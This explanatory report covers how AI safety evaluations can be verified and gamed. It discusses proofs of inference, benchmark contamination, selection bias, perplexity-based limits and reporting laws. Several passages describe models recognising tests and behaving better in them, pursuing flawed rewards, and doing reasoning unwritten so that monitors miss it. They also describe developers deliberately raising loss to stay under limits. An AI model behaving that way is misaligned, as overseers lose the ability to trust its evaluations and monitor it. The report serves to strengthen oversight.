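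Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases for cars, aircraft, railways and other systems. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so they may not be typical. Seventeen had used a structured notation. Many liked how it organised information, but four had complaints, including that the notation's details distract from the argument.

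There were also signs of box-ticking. Twelve of the 19 said they prepared safety cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract, though the same number wanted to set out their arguments systematically. One had started only because a standard required it but later decided the work was much more important than compliance. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, but only five described reviewers who tested each step of the reasoning.

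Most of those asked distrusted numerical confidence scores, and their distrust matters for any scheme that calculates safety from component values. Thirteen had a negative opinion of methods that produce such scores, and only two had used one on a real system. Some warned that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". When two other researchers, Graydon and Holloway, tried to reproduce published examples of these methods, they mostly failed or got implausible results.

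The most encouraging story is about defeaters, which are written reasons to doubt a claim. One interviewee's company had produced a safety case for every release of its product. When its engineers first deliberately looked for defeaters, they found about 25 problems they had never noticed, about 12 of them hard to fix. The improvement seems to have come from looking for doubts, since the company already had safety cases.

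A format can encourage this habit. GSN and SACM can both record defeaters, and a program can reject a safety case while any defeater is unanswered. But that rule would also reward developers for recording fewer defeaters, and Diemert and colleagues found that practitioners have no clear way to tell when they have searched for them long enough.

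## How could an outsider confirm that a reported evaluation really took place?

A correctly formatted evaluation record can still be false. The developer may have invented the answers, or tested a more cautious model than the one on sale. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) mention one form of model switching called fairwashing, in which a provider serves users a biased model but gives auditors an unbiased one.

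Selective reporting is harder to spot, because every published number is true. Suppose M complies with exactly 1% of type C requests. A test of 300 requests then has about a 5% chance of finding no compliant answers. If the developer runs 20 such tests and publishes only the best result, it has a 63% chance of publishing a perfect score.

### What the evidence has to connect

For M's record, the evidence has to link the model's weights, the 300 requests, the harness (including the system prompt, the settings and the judge), the answers and the score. If the evidence leaves out the weights, the answers may have come from another model, and if it leaves out the requests, the developer may have dropped the 20 that M handled worst.

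Most schemes make these connections with cryptographic hashes, which are checksums designed so that in practice nobody can find two files with the same checksum. A developer can publish the hash of M's weights without revealing the weights, and can't later pass off different weights as M.

### Signed records

The least demanding method uses only hashes and a digital signature. Before the test, the developer publishes the hashes of the weights and the harness, and the auditor publishes the hash of the requests. Afterwards the developer adds the hash of the answers and the score, then signs the whole record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. If a court or regulator later obtains the files, it can recompute the hashes and compare them with those in the record.

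This adds almost no overhead, but it doesn't show that M produced the answers. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the signer of such a receipt is the party under suspicion. The receipt is like a signed statement from a solver's developer that a formula is "unsatisfiable", given in place of a DRAT proof. Readers would know who was responsible if the answer was wrong, but they would have no proof to check.

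A signature may still deter lying, since a company can't easily deny making a false claim it signed. A public log could also discourage selective reporting if developers had to enter each test before running it, though they could run it privately first.

### Running the test again

An auditor can instead repeat the test through the developer's API. The auditor then knows that the service gave those answers, but not which model produced them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently, or mix answers from two models to make it harder to tell which model answered.

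Statistical tests can catch some cases where a service substitutes a different model for the one it advertises. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a service secretly sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The advertised models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, have downloadable weights, which the leading companies' models generally don't.

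Inside the laboratory, an auditor can hash the weights and run the model themselves. The new answers may still differ from the original ones, because small rounding differences between machines can change a word and then everything after it. Methods such as *DiFR* (2025) allow for these differences, but Song points out that rerunning the model with the same random seed requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed.

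To check a claim about a rate, the auditor doesn't need identical answers. If M's true rate were 1%, nine or more compliant answers in 300 would occur in fewer than one in 200 tests. An auditor who found nine would therefore have good reason to doubt the developer's report of zero. But everyone else has to trust the auditor, much as SMT-LIB's users trust an answer because two solvers agreed on it.

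### What access do outside evaluators get?

Few outsiders have the access to confirm that a reported evaluation took place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access is often limited to the API and depends on the developer's discretion. It cites the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK's AISI, and pilots by the non-government evaluators METR and Apollo Research as examples of deeper access.

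Outside evaluators also have little time. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, AISI had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days for Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access before a release was two to three weeks. OpenAI also gave at least one evaluator a model without refusal training or filters, which helps show what a model could do if its safeguards failed.

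Some evaluators now do longer exercises. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one that ran from August to October 2026. But these evaluators seem mostly to run their own tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards. Those tests may well be a better use of time than repeating the developer's, though they don't confirm the developer's figures.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip holds a secret signing key and uses it to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this for evaluations. For M, the procedure would be:

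1. The secure hardware starts a program that everyone can inspect and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs the program's hash together with the public half of the key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check that signature. The developer then encrypts M's weights, and the auditor encrypts the requests and the scoring code, so that only this hardware can read them.
3. The program hashes everything it receives, runs the test in a sandbox (an isolated area) and releases only the total score.
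4. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes to the score, and the program publishes it in a public log.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An unprotected GPU produced 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000, so the prototype was about 48 times as expensive. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, which matches the price of the processors without the protection. If M's 300 answers averaged 500 tokens, such a test would take about 23 hours and cost less than $9.

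Protection built into the GPU slows computation far less. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured a throughput loss of 11.5% to 20.2% under load, for models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on one GPU. Large models need many GPUs, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 doesn't protect its own memory or its links to other GPUs. NVIDIA's later Blackwell GPUs encrypt those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

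The bigger problem is that everyone has to trust the hardware's maker. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA's description of the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Cloud customers can perhaps accept that, but an AI developer may own the machine meant to check its claims and have months alone with it. Putting the machine in a neutral data centre would be safer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which to trust. But a failure in any one of those systems would then expose the weights and the requests.

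An attestation also shows less than a DRAT proof, which holds even if the solver that wrote it had bugs. An attestation shows only that a certain program ran on certain files, so if the scoring code counts missing answers as harmless, the chip will still sign the wrong score.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it, and it requires no special hardware. For an evaluation, the statement would be "the model whose weights have this hash gives these answers to these requests".

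Such proofs are possible because checking arithmetic can be much cheaper than doing it. Neural networks mostly multiply tables of numbers, and Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, mention a classic check for that, due to Freivalds. Suppose a developer claims this product, in which the last entry should be 50:

```
W = 1 2    X = 5 6    claimed W × X = 19 22
    3 4        7 8                    43 51
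```

The checker picks random weights for the rows, say 1 and 2, and uses them to add up the rows of the claimed product: 1 × (19, 22) + 2 × (43, 51) = (105, 124). Adding up the rows of W with the same weights gives (7, 10), and multiplying that by X gives (105, 122). The results differ, so the claim is false. The checker would have missed the error with weights of 1 and 0, but real systems draw weights from billions of possible numbers or more, so a wrong product is very unlikely to pass. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, the check takes a few million multiplications instead of a billion.

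The developer also has to keep the model's weights secret. In a proof system, the developer therefore commits to the weights and intermediate results first, then answers random questions about them. The answers pass the check only if the arithmetic was correct.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to whole evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth with the checker. Their software translates a model from ONNX into equations, proves each answer separately and bundles the proofs with the hash of the weights. A reader can then recompute the score, or the developer can hide the answers and prove only the score. They called the system "extremely slow". The table shows progress since then. Its zkLLM figures come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026),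 and its FlashProve figures come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which also describes Solberg's own system.

| System | Model | What the proof covered | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 s | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Yes |
| Lim and Yong (2026) | Llama-2, 70 billion | 5 of the 163 parts of a run | 1,259 s | No |
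| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | Windows of 1,024 tokens | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The hardware differs, so the times aren't directly comparable, and Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Still, in two years proofs have progressed from covering toy models to covering models that companies deploy.

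Proving a run with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself, which would be a heavy burden if every customer's chat had to be proved. An evaluation involves far fewer requests. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, proofs for 300 requests would cost about $19, and perhaps twice that if a second model judged the answers. Tests of agents, which can run for hours, would cost much more.

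FlashProve comes from Anthropic and outside cryptographers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in how developers are checked, but the code is public, and the protocol's security has a machine-checked proof in Lean. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says an optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard.

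Of the four methods, this is the closest to a DRAT proof. The checker doesn't have to trust the developer's software or machines, and it doesn't matter how the developer found the answers. But this proof covers 300 requests, not every possible case as a DRAT proof does for assignments.

The proof may also be about a slightly different model, because these systems need exact whole-number arithmetic and so use a converted copy of the network. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and Lim and Yong report about 85% for theirs, measured on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Benchmark scores can differ less than this, and Sable's copies of two newer Qwen models stay within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. But a shift of even one point could change whether a claim of "fewer than 1%" is true. The developer would have to serve the converted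 copy or show that it behaves like the original on type C requests.

Several groups save time by proving only a random sample of the computation. In Lim and Yong's largest run, a single false part had a 3 in 161 chance (1.9%) of landing in the sample. The developer must commit to the whole run before learning which parts the auditor will pick. Otherwise, it could keep retrying until the sample misses the false part. Song's FlashProve-Next checks samples of the original floating-point computation, so it doesn't need the converted copy. At its default settings, though, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song argues that these settings are enough to catch the usual ways of saving money, such as serving a smaller model.

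### Keeping the weights and the questions secret

The developer wants to hide the weights from the auditor, and the auditor wants to hide the questions from the developer, who could otherwise train M on them. Secure hardware can hide both, as long as its security isn't broken. A zero-knowledge proof hides only the weights, because the developer has to run M on the questions to produce the proof. An ordinary rerun through the API also sends the questions to the developer's servers.

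An auditor can partly prevent a developer from training on the test inputs by choosing them after the developer commits to the model's weights, as in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). The auditor still needs new questions for the next model. In that paper, the proof for a 512-token input took about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model.

Other techniques let a model work on encrypted questions, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that they add significant overhead.

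Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If only M's total score leaves the secure hardware, nobody can read the 300 answers and notice that the judge misunderstood ten of them.

### A genuine attestation for a misleading result

Suppose M's developer does everything properly. The secure hardware runs M with the chat website's system prompt, M answers 300 requests, and the judge finds no compliant answers. The hashes match and the signature is valid.

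The developer then sells M to other companies through an API with no system prompt. The weights are the same, so their hash still matches, but M may behave quite differently, as Fable 5.1 did without claude.ai's system prompt. If M gave harmful answers at Fable 5.1's API rate of 5.33%, it would give about 53 in response to 1,000 harmful requests, despite its perfect attested score.

An attestation can cover more than the weights. In Song's scheme, the provider commits to hidden prompts and number formats as well. Schnabl and colleagues would also run the deployed model in secure hardware, so that each answer carries a signature linking it to the audited weights and their score.

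South and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation, in which customers or auditors challenge the provider to prove which model produced particular answers. If another model wrote 10% of the answers, 29 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. This works only if the provider can't tell in advance which answers someone will challenge, and if refusing a challenge counts as failing it. An honest provider will sometimes fail if it serves the original model but can produce proofs only for the converted copy.

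None of this helps if the test was weak. The 300 requests might all be direct questions in English, while people who really want the information hide theirs in a story or spread them over several messages. M may also have learned to refuse those exact wordings, or to behave differently when it detects a test. South and colleagues concede that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Someone who knows how people misuse chatbots still has to read the requests and judge whether they are hard enough.

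## Do the failures of shared benchmarks recur in AI safety evaluation?

Most of the failures of shared benchmarks recur in AI safety evaluation, and they usually do more harm there. A SAT solver tuned to the public problems may be slow on others, but its answers are still correct, a certificate can confirm them, and users notice when it runs out of time. A chatbot tuned to a public safety test may give dangerous answers to requests outside the test. The developer may never find out, because the only person who sees such an answer may be the one who wanted it.

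### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen its questions or answers during training. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train their models on much of the public internet, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug fixes. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the tasks.

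Contamination doesn't always change scores much. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, the school maths benchmark. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well as on GSM8K.

Training on similar questions can have a larger effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with the same kind of prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have become better at what Arena users ask for, but someone who took ArenaHard as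 a measure of general quality would greatly overestimate the improvement.

With safety tests, it's hard to say where legitimate training stops. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with good answers, and some of those requests will resemble the test. If M's training included the 300 type C requests themselves, its perfect score shows only that it learned to refuse those 300. If the training included only similar requests, the score is better evidence, but how much better depends on how similar they were.

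SAT developers also had the competition problems in advance and tuned their solvers to them. But they knew which problems they had used, so the museum's researchers could look for overfitting by running old solvers on newer problems. A solver has too few adjustable settings to memorise thousands of answers by accident, whereas a large language model can memorise text that appears only a few times in its training data, and its developer may not know it was there.

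### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into a score for each model. Singh and colleagues analysed 2 million contests and found that a few large companies could test many variants of a model privately and then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. In the researchers' simulation, choosing the best of 10 variants raised the published score by about 100 points. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

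Part of such a gain can be real, since variants differ in quality and developers are supposed to choose the best one. The published score is still biased, because developers use the same votes to choose the winner and to score it. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Scoring the winner with new votes would remove this bias.

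Large companies also got more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The organisers did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had models on the Arena and had complained about how those models were treated, so these researchers had a stake in the result. The team discloses this, and much of its analysis uses public data.

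SMT-COMP's design prevented most of this. A developer could try a hundred versions of a solver privately, but the organisers ran the submitted version on problems chosen with a random seed that nobody could predict. The published results were still incomplete, because some developers withheld strong solvers after a win.

AI developers run most safety tests themselves, and nobody requires them to retest the chosen model on new requests. If a developer tests several snapshots of M and releases the one with the best score, luck will tend to inflate that score, even if the developer acts in good faith. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. A rule for safety tests could be simpler and only require the developer to test the chosen model once more, on requests that weren't used to choose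 it.

### When every model gets full marks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score too highly for it to tell them apart. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, notes that standard benchmarks now saturate quickly. The points that the best systems still miss may also reflect mistakes in the benchmark. OpenAI audited some of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that more than half of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

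Saturation happened in SMT too, where solvers can now solve nearly all the linear real arithmetic problems that SMT-COMP selects. The usual remedy is to add harder problems. People who had hard problems supplied them to SMT-LIB because they wanted solvers to get faster at them.

The aim on a safety benchmark is a perfect score, so when a model gets one, it's difficult to tell whether the model is safe or the test is easy. Small differences between models are also hard to detect. If one model complies with 0.1% of harmful requests and another with 0.3%, there is about a 30% chance that both will get a perfect score on 300 requests. Over a million harmful requests, the second model would comply about 2,000 more times than the first.

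Hard safety tests are also scarcer than hard formulas. Some people with the best attacks on a chatbot's safeguards want to use them, so they have good reason not to contribute them to a library. Researchers can write their own attacks, but publishing them helps attackers as well as other testers.

### What does a safety score measure?

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of the traditional criteria to AI. Scores on tests of the same quality should agree (convergent validity), and they should differ from scores on tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). Two tests of harmlessness should therefore rank models in roughly the same order,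 and a maths exam should rank them differently.

A simple version of the statistical model behind this treats a model's score on a safety benchmark as a weighted sum:

score = a × general ability + b × harmlessness + error

If all the quantities are standardized and uncorrelated with one another, a² is the share of the variance in models' scores that comes from general ability. With a = 0.9, that share is 81%, which leaves 19% for harmlessness and error together. The benchmark would then mostly measure general ability, even though it is labeled a safety benchmark.

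In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks have this problem. The title is their term for presenting a gain in ability as progress in safety. They reduced a set of models' scores on many ability benchmarks to one number per model, which captured about three-quarters of the variation, and measured how closely scores on various safety benchmarks followed that number. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with it. Other benchmarks showed little relation, and on a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, the more able models did worse.

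A high correlation doesn't prove a test is useless. More able models may really be more truthful, and users benefit either way. But a developer can then improve the score by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work, and the score is a poor measure of dangers that grow with ability.

Such a pattern is hard to interpret, as recent results from Anthropic's automated alignment audit show. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives misalignment scores (lower is better) for four models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time.

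| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offers this as preliminary evidence that stronger models generalise better from alignment training. Four scores would fall in this order by chance only one time in 24, so the trend may well be real. But the scores would show the same trend if larger models were simply better at passing the audit. Kaplan also acknowledges that Fable 5.2 scored highest for evaluation awareness, so it may have been the best at noticing that it was being tested.

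Solver competitions had a limited form of the validity problem. They measured how fast a solver handles one formula at a time, but most applications call a solver repeatedly, which could change the ranking. However, everyone agreed on what it meant to solve a formula, whereas AI safety researchers don't agree on what "harmless" means, so they have no shared definition to check a harmlessness benchmark against.

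### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can behave better in it than it does for ordinary users. The nearest equivalent in automated reasoning is a solver that recognises a file and prints a stored answer. SMT-COMP scrambled its files to prevent this, though the cheat would have been fairly harmless because the stored answer had to be correct to earn points. But when a model recognises a safety test, its good answers may be no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

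The problem will probably get worse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of evaluation and training as they improve. Testers can make a test look more like ordinary use, but they also need to check whether the model still recognized it as a test. If they check by asking the model or reading its written reasoning, they will miss cases where it recognized the test but didn't mention it.

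### What the remedies cost

Hiding questions is the most common defence. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025), has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. Half are for practice, and half are hidden for the official test. A group of judge models marks each answer as acceptable or not, and the system being tested then gets one of five grades. For the top grade, fewer than 0.1% of its answers can be unacceptable. Most of the other grades depend on how it compares with a set of reference models.

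Keeping a practice half also makes it possible to measure tuning. Suppose a system gives unacceptable answers to 1% of the practice prompts. With 12,000 independent prompts in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.3 percentage points between the halves. A rate of 1.5% on the hidden half would probably mean that someone had tuned the system to the practice prompts. The official grade alone wouldn't show this, so MLCommons would have to publish both rates.

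Keeping test prompts hidden protects against models memorising their wording, but it doesn't show how models respond to kinds of attack that the test leaves out. In late 2025, MLCommons published a trial version of a benchmark that adds jailbreaks, and the safety scores of 39 text models fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for badly written prompts, rerunning the test or finding out which answers the judges misunderstood, so they have to trust MLCommons. And the prompts become a little less secret each time someone tests a model through its developer's API, because the test sends them to the developer.

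Fresh questions avoid some of this, because the organisers can publish them after the test, as the SAT Competition does with its problems. But people have to write the new questions and match their difficulty to the old ones. If a model scores worse on the new set, the old questions may have leaked, or the new ones may be harder. Zhang, Da and colleagues worked hard to match theirs to GSM8K for this reason. Matching harmful requests would be harder, since there is no agreed scale for how likely a chatbot is to comply with a request.

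Paraphrasing is the closest counterpart to scrambling. A program can easily reword the 300 requests before each test, and publishing its random seed would let others repeat the process. But rewording can change whether a request is harmful, whereas the renaming and reordering done by SMT-COMP's scrambler can't change whether a formula is satisfiable. For example, "How do I get into someone's locked car?" suggests theft, while "How do I get into a locked car?" doesn't. Someone therefore has to check the new versions, and a model may still recognise a familiar request in different words.

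With rotation, the organisers replace part of the test each year and publish the retired questions, so outsiders can inspect old results after a delay. But scores become harder to compare between years, because a score may change with the questions even if the model stays the same, as may have happened with Fable 5 on claude.ai. Testers can solve this by running older models on the new questions, if those models are still available. Chatbot Arena's organisers had quietly stopped showing users 205 of its 243 public models, although they officially listed only 47 as retired.

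The best arrangement for safety is probably to combine a public practice set with a hidden set that an outside body runs, and to retire some of the hidden questions each year. Somebody would still have to pay people to keep writing new requests.

### A yardstick for limiting AI

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a shared measure that would avoid many of these problems, and Anthropic replied that the measure would create others. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and use it to help set common limits on AI development.

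A tester calculates perplexity by giving a model part of a text and recording the probability it assigned to the actual next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the tester looks up the probability of "chocolate" after "I really like". The tester then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the average is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or about 0.77. This average is called the log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better. Perplexity itself is e^0.77, or about 2.2, as if the model were choosing between roughly two equally likely tokens each time.

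OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity has fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than before.

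### The case for perplexity

Pachocki's main argument is that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of text. On this view, other training methods mostly harness that intelligence. A measure of prediction can therefore give warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for. Ordinary benchmarks can't do this, because someone has to think of an ability before testing for it.

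Perplexity also has practical advantages. It summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't saturate as an exam does. Developers can measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They would then have a warning before reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for doing tasks well. The measure also works no matter how much of the research AI systems do themselves.

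*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't claim to know what they will be. If OpenAI's figure kept falling from 0.732 at the recent rate, it would enter that range in about two and a half months. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. The proposal doesn't give a value or a start date for the first limit (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

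### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's figures and publishes Anthropic's. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss doesn't include anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 lists some of Kaplan's figures, comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

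| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the Claude figures can be compared only with one another.

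Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure. Under a limit, a developer wants its model to look worse than it is, whereas entrants in the SAT Competition or on Chatbot Arena want their systems to look better. The developer could change the end of pretraining or the format of the test data so that the loss rises while the finished model stays just as strong. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so the developer would sacrifice almost nothing. To get a low score on a capability index, it would have to make a worse product or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z could be very capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains one.

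A limit also reverses the usual effect of contamination. If the test text leaked into the training data, the loss would fall and the model would appear closer to the limit, so developers would have good reason to keep the text out. But the protections used in solver competitions wouldn't stop a developer from making its model do badly on purpose. A solver can produce a certificate to prove that it found an answer, but a developer has no comparable way to prove that its model couldn't have predicted the text better.

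Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic rewards), and a flaw in one can teach a model to pursue the reward instead of the intended goal. Kaplan also cites the misalignment scores above, because the models with stronger pretraining did better.

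A serious counterargument is that a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI has found this effect and that some recent models from both companies have become harder to monitor in related ways, but expects the models used for monitoring to improve as well.

### Which measure is better?

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but not against Pachocki's proposal for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", which would make loss one measure among several. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki had already named two weaknesses, the neglect of later training and the difficulty of comparing companies.

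That difficulty arises partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one divides the text into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.72. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing these averages would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Several people at OpenAI replied that this is easy to adjust for, and dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference. The companies would also have to use the same text, and someone would have to keep it secret from all of them.

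Instead of a single limit, Kaplan would track loss, ability after all training, success at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already published figures on the last of these in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Together these measures cover more of what matters, but a capability index has the weaknesses of the benchmarks in it, including saturation, contamination and sensitivity to settings. In Kaplan's comparison, the Claude models ran in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models ran in their public one.

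Larsen and colleagues support even a simple perplexity limit, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI down. They expect others to notice the worst gaming, so the rules could improve over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company could then catch up very quickly if it broke the agreement or the limit ended.

Both approaches need outsiders with deep access. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. Kaplan wants evaluators to work inside the companies and test models that the public can't use. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to introduce this arrangement.

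## What do AI laws require developers to report, and in what form?

The EU and California require the biggest AI developers to report on the safety of their models, and New York will from 1 January 2027. None of the three prescribes a file format for safety test results, so most of what developers send or publish is prose.

| Rules | Who reports | Who receives reports | What developers publish | Maximum fine |
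|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models | The European Commission's AI Office | Summaries, where needed to manage the risks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A safety framework and reports on models | $1 million per violation |
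| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's fines could be far larger. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could owe up to €300 million. The same limit applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. New York's attorney general will also be able to sue large developers over false statements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. These penalties may stop a developer from inventing 300 refusals, which a format can't do.

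### The EU's Model Report

ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Article 53* requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. For models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Annex XI* also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, with their criteria and metrics. The developer may use public test protocols or its own methods.

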